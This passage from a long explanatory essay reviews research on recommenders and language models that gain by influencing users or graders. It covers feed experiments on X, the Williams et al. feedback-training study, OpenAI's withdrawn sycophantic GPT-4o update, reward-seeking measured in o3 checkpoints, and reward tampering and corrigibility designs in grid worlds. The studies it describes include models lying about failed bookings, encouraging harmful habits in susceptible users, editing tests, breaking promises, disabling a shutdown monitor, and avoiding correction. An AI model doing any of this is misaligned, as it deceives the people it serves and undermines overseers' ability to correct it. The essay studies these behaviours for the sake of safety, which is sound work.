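Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement than the short-horizon one, so a designer who looked only at engagement would have released it. But judged by users' initial tastes, what they chose was worthless.

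The penalized long-horizon recommender has by far the highest sum, but the researchers trained it to maximize that sum, so the result is weak evidence that its users were better off. Its engagement was also 30% lower than the unpenalized version's. Carroll and colleagues call this reduction slight, but a company might disagree.

In practice, the designer wouldn't know users' real tastes and would have to rely on the network's estimates. When the researchers also trained the recommenders on simulated users, the network estimated the unpenalized long-horizon recommender's sum at 7.17, when it was really 3.36. Its estimate for the penalized one was close, at 15.15 against a true 15.52. The estimates therefore ranked the two correctly but more than doubled the worse one's sum. A designer could use the method to choose between recommenders, but shouldn't treat a good estimate as proof of safety.

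All three groups of researchers simulated users who could change in ways that a recommender could gain from. Their simulations show that recommenders trained with common methods can find ways to gain from changing users, sometimes even when the designer has tried to prevent it. The simulations can't show whether real people change in the same ways, or by how much. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting where the recommender would act on its incentive to change users, and that real users' tastes probably depend on many beliefs that the simulation leaves out.

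### Experiments on real feeds

Researchers have measured some effects on real people by changing their feeds at random. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues ran two experiments on X. In one, they moved a random half of the participants from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one. In the other, they moved a random half from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one. The table gives the effect of each move after seven weeks, in percentage points.

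| Outcome | Algorithm switched on (1,206 people) | Algorithm switched off (3,759 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Shares Republicans' policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Doesn't have a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

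All the effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off were. Switching it on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index of all the policy and news questions. Neither change significantly affected which party people identified with, how warmly they felt toward each party, or their well-being.

Gauthier and colleagues explain the difference partly by whom people follow. The algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, whose posts still appear in the chronological feed after the algorithm is turned off. Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) says the effects persist after users return to a chronological feed. That is a reasonable inference, but the researchers didn't switch the algorithm on and then off for the same people. Those who started on the chronological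 feed had also chosen it over X's default, so they may respond to the algorithm differently from other users.

This makes earlier null results harder to interpret. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. These users saw quite different political content and used the platforms less, but their political attitudes and polarization didn't detectably change. Gauthier and colleagues point out that such a test can miss an effect that happened earlier and lasted. They also cite studies of YouTube and Google search that found little evidence of "filter bubbles", in which people see only views they already hold.

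Other experiments change the feed directly. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign. The extension moved posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes down the feed for some participants and up for others. Seeing fewer of these posts made people feel about 2 points warmer toward the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them colder by a similar amount. University of Washington's *Study shows feed reordering can lower partisan hostility without removing posts* (2026) reports that the warming occurred across political affiliations. Nobody knows how long the warming lasts. The experiment shows that the order of posts can affect people's feelings,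 but the researchers chose the order, so it doesn't show how X's own algorithm affects them.

Audits of what feeds promote are even further from measuring whether users change. Timothy Graham, of Queensland University of Technology, cites a 2022 study which found that Twitter amplified the mainstream right more than the left in six of seven countries. That study measured what people saw, which may not have changed them.

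None of these experiments shows that a platform gained by changing people's attitudes. In the X experiment, the algorithm increased engagement and shifted opinions, but it may have increased engagement just by picking livelier posts and shifted opinions as a side effect. The version that Milli and colleagues studied earlier that year ranked tweets by people's likely reactions to each one, which requires no plan to change anybody. To show a gain, researchers would have to find that people became more profitable to serve because their opinions had shifted.

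### Baseline, measure and limit

Unlike outside researchers, a designer who runs her own platform can assign new users to different feeds before any algorithm has affected them. She needs a baseline feed to show how people would have changed without the new recommender. This could be random or chronological, though a chronological feed works best for new users, because existing users may follow accounts that an algorithm suggested. Kanwal and Tran argue that the right baseline depends on the setting, and that a designer might compare an educational system with a human tutor. They also warn that not intervening is a poor baseline for someone whose existing habits are harmful, such as an addict.

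Next she needs to measure how far the two groups have moved apart. She can't observe tastes directly, but she can give everyone the same test, such as choosing from the same twenty videos, and compare their choices. She shouldn't compare only the averages, because the recommender in the polarization simulation moved left-wing users to the left and right-wing users to the right. The average could therefore stay the same while nearly everybody changed. Comparing people who started with similar views would reveal these changes.

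Then she can set a limit. Kanwal and Tran propose an "influence budget". If $\Delta_t$ is the distance at step $t$ between people's expected preferences under the recommender and under the baseline, a recommender is acceptable only if

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\Delta_t\le B \quad\text{and}\quad \Delta_t\le\delta_{\max}\ \text{for every } t.$$

Suppose the weekly distances are 1, 2, 3, 3 and 3, and the budget $B$ is 10. The running total reaches 9 in the fourth week and 12 in the fifth, so the recommender exceeds its budget even though the distance stopped growing after the third week. A lasting change keeps using up the budget, while a large change that quickly wears off uses little of it. Measuring change this way makes sense if lasting changes are the main worry.

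Kanwal and Tran describe the second condition as a limit on the speed of change, but as written it limits $\Delta_t$, how far people are from the baseline at any one time. Someone who moves 3 points from the baseline would break a limit of 2 whether the move took a day or a year. To control speed, the designer should limit how much $\Delta_t$ grows from one step to the next. The paper reports no experiments and leaves the baseline, the distance measure and the limits for others to choose.

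These checks measure how users change, but not whether the recommender gains from changing them. To test for that, the designer can use Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition, which says that a recommender "exploits" user tampering if it would make different recommendations had it learned in a world where recommendations couldn't affect what people prefer. In a simulator, she can train one copy on users whose preferences can change and another on users whose preferences can't. If the copies recommend different things, the first is responding to the way its recommendations change people. She then has to look at what it does differently, since it may simply be teaching beginners the basics before the harder lessons.

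She can also look for a gain among real users by giving both groups the same neutral feed for a week after some months. If the people who had the new recommender now click more than the baseline group, the recommender has probably changed them in a way that makes them more profitable. She should count everyone originally in each group, including those who quit. Otherwise, a recommender that drives away unprofitable users will appear to have changed the rest.

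### Whether people wanted to change

Ashton and Franklin (2022) object to checks of this kind in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out. If a recommender gave him a taste for mushrooms, he would benefit. They criticize the random-feed baseline because it ignores such wishes, and conclude that "causal analysis alone won't cut it". In their view, only a person's meta-preferences, meaning preferences about their own preferences, can distinguish a welcome change from an unwelcome one.

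The objection is strong against a fixed limit. Alice asked her video app for cooking lessons. If the app gradually gives her a taste for them, she may end up as far from the baseline as someone who acquired a taste for outrage, and an influence budget would treat the two changes alike. Kanwal and Tran also call their limits meta-preferences, but the budget applies the same rule about change to everyone, whatever each person wants.

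Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender should predict how an item would change someone and ask for consent first, much as film ratings warn viewers about a film's content. It could also show people the preferences it has inferred. Someone who learns that the system has classified him as a fan of 1970s musicals could answer that this was a passing mood. But the system can't ask about a change it hasn't predicted, so asking for consent depends on causal analysis, even if that analysis may not be enough.

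Limits on change can also be used as warnings. Carroll and colleagues proposed in 2022 that a large departure from the safe shifts should prompt further investigation, and acknowledged that their method would penalize some harmless recommenders. If the change in Alice's tastes triggers a warning, the designer can look up what Alice asked for. The designer then needs to know the meta-preferences only of users whose tastes have changed a lot, rather than everyone's in advance.

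As in Bob's case, a recommender might obtain consent by changing people's meta-preferences too. Ashton and Franklin concede this. They think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, but say nobody knows how easily a recommender could change them. The designer can reduce the risk by telling people in the baseline group, whom the new recommender hasn't influenced, how similar users changed and asking whether they would want that for themselves. If most of them say no while most of the changed users say they are glad, she should suspect that the recommender produced the approval along with the change. The baseline group may still be wrong about what they would come to value, as Paul's argument about transformative experiences suggests, so their refusal is a reason to investigate but isn't conclusive.

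## Checking whether a language model gains by manipulating users or graders

A recommender can influence people only through what it shows them, but a language model talks to them, so it can also flatter them, leave things out or lie. Some models can also run programs and edit files, possibly including those that determine their scores. An evaluator therefore has to check whether a model could gain by manipulating the people or tampering with the programs that judge it, and whether training has taught it to do so.

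### Hacking, tampering and persuasion

Reward hacking means scoring well in a way the designers didn't intend. The AI that circled for points in CoastRunners is a standard example. It exploited the difference between collecting points and racing well, without changing the scoring rules.

Reward tampering means improperly changing the process that produces the reward. If a developer asks a model to fix a program and scores it by whether the program passes certain tests, the model can tamper by rewriting the tests. In feedback tampering, the model changes a person's judgment. For example, an assistant that fails to book a flight might tell the customer that it succeeded and get a thumbs-up.

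Researchers often use "reward hacking" for all of this. For example, *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to any behavior that scores highly without solving the task in the intended way.

If approval is the goal, lying to a customer is similar to rewriting a test, because the customer's beliefs help determine the score, just as the test file does. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all bookings succeed, and customers give a thumbs-up 90% of the time when they have a flight and 10% of the time when they don't. A thumbs-up then means a 90% chance that the flight is booked. If the assistant lies whenever a booking fails, customers approve 90% of the time whether or not they have a flight, so a thumbs-up leaves the chance at 50%. The chance would also be 50% if the assistant altered the ratings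 database to record a thumbs-up for every conversation. Both methods raise the score and make it useless as evidence of whether a flight is booked.

### Training on ratings from simulated users

Carroll, who led the work on Alice and Bob, also helped test whether a language model would learn such behavior from ordinary ratings. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. After each round of conversations, the researchers used a training method called KTO to make the liked replies more likely and the disliked ones less likely. They repeated this until the ratings stopped improving.

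They chose four kinds of conversation in which bad behavior might earn good ratings, and generated 128,000 different openings.

| Conversation | Why bad behavior earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like talk | Users wanted support for a harmful habit | To encourage the habit |
| Booking a trip | Users couldn't see that the booking tool had failed | To claim success, or talk users out of the trip |
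| Advice about a risky step | Users who took the step enjoyed it at first, and then rated the chatbot | To leave out the bad consequences |
| Political questions | Users liked agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

The model learned these behaviors within a few rounds, and they became more extreme as training went on. Google's Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful.

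The researchers made every simulated user in these runs reward bad behavior, but the model might still have failed to learn it. The best-rated replies conflicted with its safety training, and it could discover them only through random variation in what it wrote. The conversations lasted just one or two exchanges, so a short horizon doesn't prevent manipulation when a single misleading reply is enough to earn a high rating. The researchers also tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became too unstable to show whether longer planning makes manipulation worse.

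### When only 2% of users are susceptible

Many real people would give a thumbs-down to a chatbot that encouraged their drug habit. The researchers therefore changed the therapy-like conversations so that most users rewarded sound advice and only a "gameable" minority rewarded encouragement of harmful habits. Background at the start of each conversation portrayed gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those habits in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

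An example with invented numbers shows why so small a group matters. Suppose 2% of users are gameable. Sound advice pleases 80% of ordinary users and 40% of gameable ones, while encouragement pleases 10% of ordinary users and 90% of gameable ones. Giving everyone sound advice gets 79.2% approval, and encouraging everyone gets 11.6%. The model gets the most approval, 80.2%, by encouraging only the gameable users. A developer who looked only at the total would see a one-point rise and might attribute it to better personalization.

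Hiding the users' descriptions might not help. Williams and colleagues got the same result when they didn't describe anyone as gullible in the background, because the model could use other differences between the two groups.

Standard tests mostly missed the problem. The researchers gave their trained models two tests for sycophancy, a tendency to flatter and agree, and one for toxic language. The models often scored about the same as before training, even when every user in training had been gameable. When only 2% had been, any difference disappeared. The tests use their own prompts, which may lack the cues that lead the model to treat someone as gameable.

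Paid raters are less exposed to this kind of targeting. A model usually has no information about the person who will rate its reply, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general.

### What safety data and AI judges did

Developers would probably not train on user ratings alone, so Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards. They first mixed standard examples of safe and unsafe replies into the training data. This barely reduced the harmful behavior in the therapy-like conversations, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. But it improved the models' scores on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on those scores would have thought the safeguard was working.

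The other safeguard used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations before training. The researchers gave the judge a general instruction, gave it a list of principles, or had it score harm from 1 to 5 and rejected anything above 2. In another version, they used the rejected replies as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was best in every case, and the benefits of different versions didn't add up when they were combined.

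With a judge in place, the booking assistant stopped claiming success when the tool had failed. Instead it learned to discourage customers from traveling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The judge was much worse at detecting this. In the therapy-like and political conversations, the judge removed most of the clearly harmful examples, but the model still learned harmful behavior from the borderline ones that remained. Hu and colleagues describe a similar risk, that penalizing the cheating a monitor detects may teach the model to cheat in ways the monitor can't detect.

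A customer who wrongly thinks she has a flight still lacks what she wants, but one who has lost interest in the trip gets what she now prefers by staying at home. The satisfaction view therefore faces the same problem with her as with Bob. Her new preference is weak evidence that she is better off at home, because the assistant would have raised doubts about any trip it couldn't book.

Reading the model's reasoning didn't reliably expose the manipulation either. When the researchers had one of the trained models reason in a private scratchpad before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading what the user had said. They call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning". A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, so we can't tell from the scratchpad whether the model meant well or was pretending.

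The study's main limitation is that no real people took part. The researchers call their setup for the risky-advice conversations unrealistic, but they argue that the problem can arise even if only a small minority of real users reward harmful replies. The ratings of Claude that Sharma and colleagues studied make that plausible. The researchers also cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead human raters about whether answers were correct, though the stakes were much lower.

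### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It thinks the ratings probably made this worse, because users sometimes favor agreeable replies. In some cases, the model's memory of earlier conversations also increased the sycophancy.

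OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

Before the release, some expert testers thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI relied on the users' reaction and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. The user trial measured thumbs ratings, choices between two replies and how much people used the model, so it wasn't an independent check on a model that had just learned to earn thumbs-up ratings. Measuring more approval can't show whether training has made approval a worse sign of quality.

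This episode involved real users, unlike the simulations, but it is much weaker as an experiment. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and gives no figures for how often the model was sycophantic, so we can't tell how much the ratings contributed. The episode also doesn't establish feedback tampering, because people may have liked flattery all along, in which case the model exploited their taste without changing it.

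The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and said OpenAI would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with replies people come to regret, but it won't help with people like Bob, who come to approve of what the system did to them.

### From flattery to the scoring process

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) had already studied whether a language model that learns to flatter people might go on to tamper with its own scoring. They trained models on a sequence of tasks that started with sycophancy, and found some cases of more serious tampering. But Williams and colleagues point out that the sequence was carefully designed to produce tampering, and that it was still very rare. The experiment is therefore better evidence that flattery can lead to tampering than that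 it usually does.

*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes models in four simpler games with built-in loopholes, one of which allowed reward tampering. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

In a study Anthropic published in November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues asked whether learning to cheat at training tasks affects how a model behaves elsewhere. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites this study as evidence that rewarding a model for behavior its developers didn't intend can make it misbehave in situations unlike its training. Hu and colleagues cite the same study as support for the possibility that reward hacking leads to sabotage of research.

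One explanation is that while pleasing its grader and doing its task earn the same reward, a model doesn't need to distinguish between them. Cheating is rewarded only when the two differ, so a model that learns to cheat may also learn to treat the grader's approval as a separate goal. The effect shrinks, but doesn't always disappear, when developers reduce the conflict between what they reward and what they tell the model they want.

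### Whom a model follows when the grader disagrees

A model is "reward-seeking" if it works out what its grader rewards and acts accordingly, whether it pursues approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. This differs from reward hacking, since a reward-seeking model may choose not to cheat. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a model that could fake its way past some tests but decides not to because a grader would probably notice. The boat in CoastRunners did cheat, but it wasn't reward-seeking in this sense because it had no concept of a grader.

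A reward-seeking model is hard to identify because it behaves like a well-intentioned one as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what models believed about the grader. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents described a grader that preferred one style of code and users who preferred another. For the other copy, they swapped these preferences. The documents never described how an AI behaved, so the models couldn't learn the behavior by imitation.

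The researchers described both sides because describing only one had misled them. A model that had learned to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style, concluded that the leadership must want it too, and adopted it. A model can't please both the grader and the users if they want opposite things.

Let $R_1$ be the rate at which the first copy uses the style its grader prefers, and $R_2$ the rate at which the second copy uses that same style, which its own grader dislikes. The measure of reward-seeking is

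$$\Delta=\ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1}-\ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}.$$

A positive $\Delta$ means the model tends to side with the grader. With odds instead of percentages, the researchers can compare a common style with a rare one.

The researchers tested the method on three models, each trained to please a different party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the party that the model was trained to please. The exception was the model trained to please users, which sided slightly with the grader in three of four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to that model's weak training rather than to the method.

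They then studied four saved versions from a training run of OpenAI's o3. The run aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, whether the grader conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. Their behavior changed much less when the conflict didn't involve the grader. The shift toward the grader was clear in two of the four main sets of tasks and uncertain in the other two.

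Code style is harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted editing tool, and then could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did so. In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the opposite of what the grader rewarded.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
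|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader wanted the task finished roughly doubled the early version's odds of breaking the promise and multiplied the late version's by almost 70. The late version had already broken its promise close to 87% of the time before reading any documents, so the documents in which the grader rewarded honesty accounted for most of the difference. After reading those, it broke its promise only 9% of the time, even though it had learned that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. A developer who saw only that result would have thought the model was honest. A second test, in which models could falsify reports to regulators, showed a similar pattern.

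Models that had learned to cheat at coding also responded more to the grader's preferences. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, supplied versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 that had learned to edit the tests that scored them. On short coding tasks, the original gpt-oss-120b's use of one style changed by an average of 33 percentage points when the grader's preference was swapped, while the cheating version's changed by 86. For Kimi K2.5, the change was 2 points for the original and 15 for the cheating version.

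These results come from a single training run of one family of models. The o3 versions had no safety training, so the rates don't apply to the o3 that the public used. Most of the tasks were short. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in ways the researchers didn't check for.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports a replication on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after similar training, and found no such effect. Olmo's training may not have made it reward-seeking, or the method may have missed it. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents many times before the method worked, and they warn that a failure to find reward-seeking in a new model could just mean the documents need more work. Still, the replication is a good reason not to assume that all such training has this effect.

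### Why the tendency spreads during training

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains the spread of traits with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. In its simplest form, if each kind of reply becomes more common in proportion to its reward, a trait's share changes by

$$\Delta \bar z=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w},$$

where $z$ is 1 for replies with the trait and 0 for others, $\bar z$ is the trait's current share, $w$ is the reward and $\bar w$ is the average reward. The covariance measures how far the trait and the reward go together.

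Suppose 10% of replies flatter the user and earn an average reward of 0.9, while the rest average 0.6. The overall average is 0.63 and the covariance between flattery and reward is 0.027, so the share of flattering replies rises by 0.027/0.63, or about 4 points, to 14%. Flattery would also spread if replies were rewarded for being better informed and those replies happened to be more flattering. If no reply flattered the user, the covariance would be zero and training would not increase flattery. In experiments with a simple artificial policy, traits became more common when they went with higher reward and less common when they went with lower reward.

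Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, develops Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical account of these pressures. Arguments about why traits spread have mostly been qualitative, and the researchers want measurements that can test these arguments. They also hope identifying the pressures behind bad traits will let developers deal with the cause.

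*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to explore one such argument, that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Suppose a coding trick gains 0.5 points in one environment and nothing elsewhere, while working out what the grader will reward gains 0.05 points everywhere. If the model trains only in that one environment, the trick gains ten times as much. But if it trains equally in 100 environments including that one, the trick gains an average of only 0.005 points, a tenth of the gain from working out what the grader will reward.

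In the toy model, enough variety in training can make reasoning about reward the dominant strategy, even if it starts out very rare. This is awkward for developers, who usually train a model on more varied tasks to stop it from relying on narrow tricks. But the argument doesn't imply that every varied training run produces a reward-seeking model, since other strategies that work on every task, such as understanding the request properly, can spread too.

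### What an evaluator should measure

An evaluator should measure how a model treats susceptible users separately from everyone else. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible and the model misleads half of them. A random sample of 500 conversations would contain about five misleading ones, which are easy to dismiss as noise. If the evaluator instead writes 250 pairs of conversations that differ only in the user's background, with one susceptible user in each pair, the model will mislead about 125 of the susceptible users and hardly any of the others.

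An evaluator may not know which details mark a user as susceptible. To find out, she can look for users who gave high ratings to replies that independent reviewers judged harmful, and build the test from conversations like theirs. Williams and colleagues stress that the test has to resemble the conversations the model trained on, because the model may behave well in other conversations. Outside evaluators usually can't see the training conversations, so the developer has to run the test or share the data.

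The evaluator also needs a measure of success other than approval. For the booking assistant, she can check whether the flight exists. For therapy-like conversations, she needs some indicator of how people are doing, such as whether they are using drugs less.

Finally, she should test the model where the grader's wishes conflict with the user's interests. Stating the conflict in a prompt is unreliable, because some models recognize it as a test. In one example that Højmark and colleagues collected, a model sided with users because it thought the graders would reward that. Changing the model's beliefs through training avoids some of this problem, though more capable models may learn to notice such changes too.

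The evaluator can run the same test on successive versions of the model during training. Biases in the documents could distort any single result, but they can't easily explain a change between versions. Højmark and colleagues suggest that developers could treat a sudden increase in how often the model sides with the grader as a warning that they are rewarding something they didn't intend. Nobody has yet shown that this warning would come early enough to be useful.

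## Designing an objective that gains nothing from influence

An evaluator who finds that a system gains by changing its users or its grader can penalize that behavior, but the system may then find another way to get the same benefit. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of an AI crossing a small grid to reach a target. It has to pass a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, and a button elsewhere disables these requests. If the AI is rewarded only for reaching the target, it ignores the request. If the designer forbids ignoring requests, it makes a detour to press the button first. If she rewards it for accepting requests, it loops back over the tile to get one.

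She could penalize pressing the button too, but she would have to think of every such button in advance. Several researchers have therefore looked for objectives under which an AI gains nothing from influence.

### Tracing the path from action to reward

Researchers can check an objective by drawing a causal influence diagram. A square stands for the system's decision, a diamond for its reward, and circles for everything else that matters. An arrow from one shape to another means the first can directly affect the second. Arrows into the square show what the system knows when it decides. The system can gain reward by changing something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from the decision to the reward.

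A recommender rewarded for each click can affect a user's later opinions through the posts it shows her. Those opinions affect what she clicks, so the recommender could gain by changing them. The opinions she held before seeing the posts also affect her clicks, but the posts can't change those earlier opinions, so the recommender can't gain by trying to.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, call this an "instrumental control incentive" and define it with a thought experiment. Suppose the recommender's best policy is to show an outrage post, which gets a click 60% of the time. Now imagine showing the same post to the same user, but with the opinions that a neutral post would have left her with. If she would then click only 40% of the time, the recommender owes part of its success to changing her opinions. (The percentages are invented.)

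They prove that without such a path there is no incentive, whatever the numbers are. With a path, some numbers produce an incentive and others may not. A designer can therefore use a diagram to rule out an incentive, but not to prove that one exists or to measure its strength. She also has to draw the right diagram, and *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) warns that the right nodes and arrows for a real training setup are often unclear.

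Everitt, Carey and colleagues propose rewarding the recommender for predicted clicks instead of real ones, using a separate model of the user's original opinions. Changing her opinions then no longer affects the reward, but the recommender still gains by showing her posts she would like. The model has to predict what she would click on with her original opinions. If the designer trains it on clicks from people whose opinions earlier posts have already changed, it will reward the recommender for posts that suit those changed opinions. The designer could avoid this by training the model to predict how each post would do if it were offered on its own.

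Researchers have since applied such diagrams to many other problems, including deception, as *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) notes. *MONA* (2025) uses the same path rule to show which later events a short-sighted system has no reason to control.

### Rocks and diamonds

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) compares several designs in a grid world where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants only diamonds, so she values each diamond in the area at +1 per step and each rock at −1, but the agent's reward function starts with these values reversed. If the agent walks onto the user's square, she corrects both values. Two other squares each store one of the values, and the agent flips a value's sign by stepping on its square.

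An ordinary reinforcement learning agent maximizes whatever reward it will receive. It flips the diamond value to +1, leaves the rock value at +1, and collects both. One diamond and one rock then earn it 2 points a step, though the pair is worth 0 by the user's standard.

One remedy, which Everitt, Hutter and colleagues trace to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, is to have the agent evaluate all future states with its current reward function. The agent then gains nothing by flipping the diamond value, because its current function still assigns diamonds −1. But it may still have a reason to avoid the user, depending on how it predicts its own later behavior.

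A "change-aware" agent (my label) foresees that it will take the rocks out again once the user has corrected it. That would be a loss under its current reward function, so it avoids her and gathers rocks. An assistant built this way and told to keep Alice on her diet would have a reason to avoid any conversation where she might mention that her doctor has cleared her to stop.

A "change-blind" agent plans as if it will always pursue its present reward function. It doesn't expect to lose reward by meeting the user, so it doesn't avoid her. Once she corrects it, it gathers diamonds, though it may have to remove rocks it pushed in earlier. It also has no reason to look for her, so in a grid where she stood off its route, it could go on gathering rocks indefinitely.

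Another design, the direct learner, treats the intended reward function as an unknown fact and the user's correction as evidence about it, as in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. If the agent knows the user is trustworthy, it visits her as soon as possible and then gathers diamonds. A source it knew to be unreliable wouldn't change its estimate of the reward function.

The last design uses the reward function the agent would have had if it had followed some fixed, safe policy, such as walking to the user and staying there. Once the agent has learned how the user makes corrections, it can predict that she would have told it to gather diamonds, so it gathers them. Its actions can't change what would have happened under that policy.

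In the table, $S_t$ is the state of the grid at step $t$, $\Theta_t$ is the agent's reward function at that step, and $k$ is the step at which the agent is deciding. $\Theta_*$ is the intended reward function, and $\tilde\Theta_t$ is the reward function the agent would have had at step $t$ under the safe policy.

| Design | Reward it adds up | What it does about the user | What it collects |
|---|---|---|---|
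| Ordinary | $R(S_t;\Theta_t)$ | Changes its own reward function instead | Rocks and diamonds |
| Current reward, change-aware | $R(S_t;\Theta_k)$ | Avoids her | Rocks |
| Current reward, change-blind | $R(S_t;\Theta_k)$ | Accepts correction | Diamonds |
| Direct learning | $R(S_t;\Theta_*)$, as estimated | Seeks her out | Diamonds |
| Counterfactual | $R(S_t;\tilde\Theta_t)$, as predicted | Predicts her correction | Diamonds |

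The change-aware and change-blind agents add up the same rewards, and a designer may choose between them without noticing. Earlier analyses suggest that Q-learning may naturally produce change-blind agents, while some versions of a related method called SARSA may produce change-aware ones. Because change-aware agents protect their reward function, they do have an advantage if accidental damage to it is a bigger danger than a mistake in it.

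### What the results assume

These results depend on three assumptions, each ruling out certain arrows in the diagram. The first is that the reward function is private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people can inspect it, the agent may gain by changing it to look more cooperative.

The second assumption is that the reward function carries no information about how the world works. If it does, a change-aware agent might alter it just to see how the user reacts. The change-blind agent doesn't need this assumption, because it plans as if it will never see its later reward functions.

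The third assumption is that rewards depend on the state of the world and not on the reward function. If the agent's current reward function rewarded it for having a certain reward function tomorrow, the agent would have a reason to install that function. Direct learning needs similar assumptions about the data the user provides.

The assumptions are plausible when the reward function is a file on a protected computer, but much less so when it stands for a person's preferences. Bob's preferences affect what he reads, whom he talks to and how he votes, so they aren't private in this sense. The proposal to let Diana's reward function score changes in herself breaks the third assumption by design. A system that safely ignores changes to its own code may therefore still gain by changing a user.

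### Accepting correction without losing anything

Hudson's design gives an agent a reason to accept correction even if it knows that it can be corrected. The designer first lets the agent refuse any update at no cost. She then scores each action by the long-run reward that the agent predicts if it takes the action and refuses updates, and adds a small bonus for accepting them. The agent maximizes only this immediate score:

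$$R_C(s,a_i)=Q(s,a_0)+\delta\cdot\mathbb{1}[i=1].$$

Here $a_0$ means taking action $a$ while refusing updates, $a_1$ means taking it while accepting them, $Q$ is the predicted long-run reward, and $\delta$ is the bonus, which the agent receives only when $i=1$.

Suppose going straight to the target is worth 10 if the agent refuses shutdown requests and 5 if it accepts them, and pressing the button first is worth 8 either way. With its original goal, the agent goes straight to the target and refuses. With the new score and a bonus of 0.1, going straight to the target and accepting scores 10.1, while pressing the button and accepting scores 8.1. The agent therefore goes straight to the target and accepts any request. It would also gain nothing by talking the designer out of sending one, because the score assumes that no request takes effect.

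Hudson also described this goal to three language models in a prompt. The models had coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and they were told that a monitor would shut them down if it detected them planning to cheat. When told only to pass the tests, and that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. With the transformed goal, they disabled it 1% of the time, but they still tried to cheat in about 92% of cases. The design makes a system accept correction without improving its objective. If the original goal was to earn approval, the system would still gain by flattering people until someone corrected it.

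### Fooling the reward function

An agent that leaves its reward function alone may still feed it false information. In another version of the grid world, the agent and its reward function see only four squares at a time, and the agent can attach pictures of diamonds to its own camera. It earns the most reward by covering all four squares with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area. Similarly, the booking assistant misled the people who rated it when it told customers that a failed booking had succeeded.

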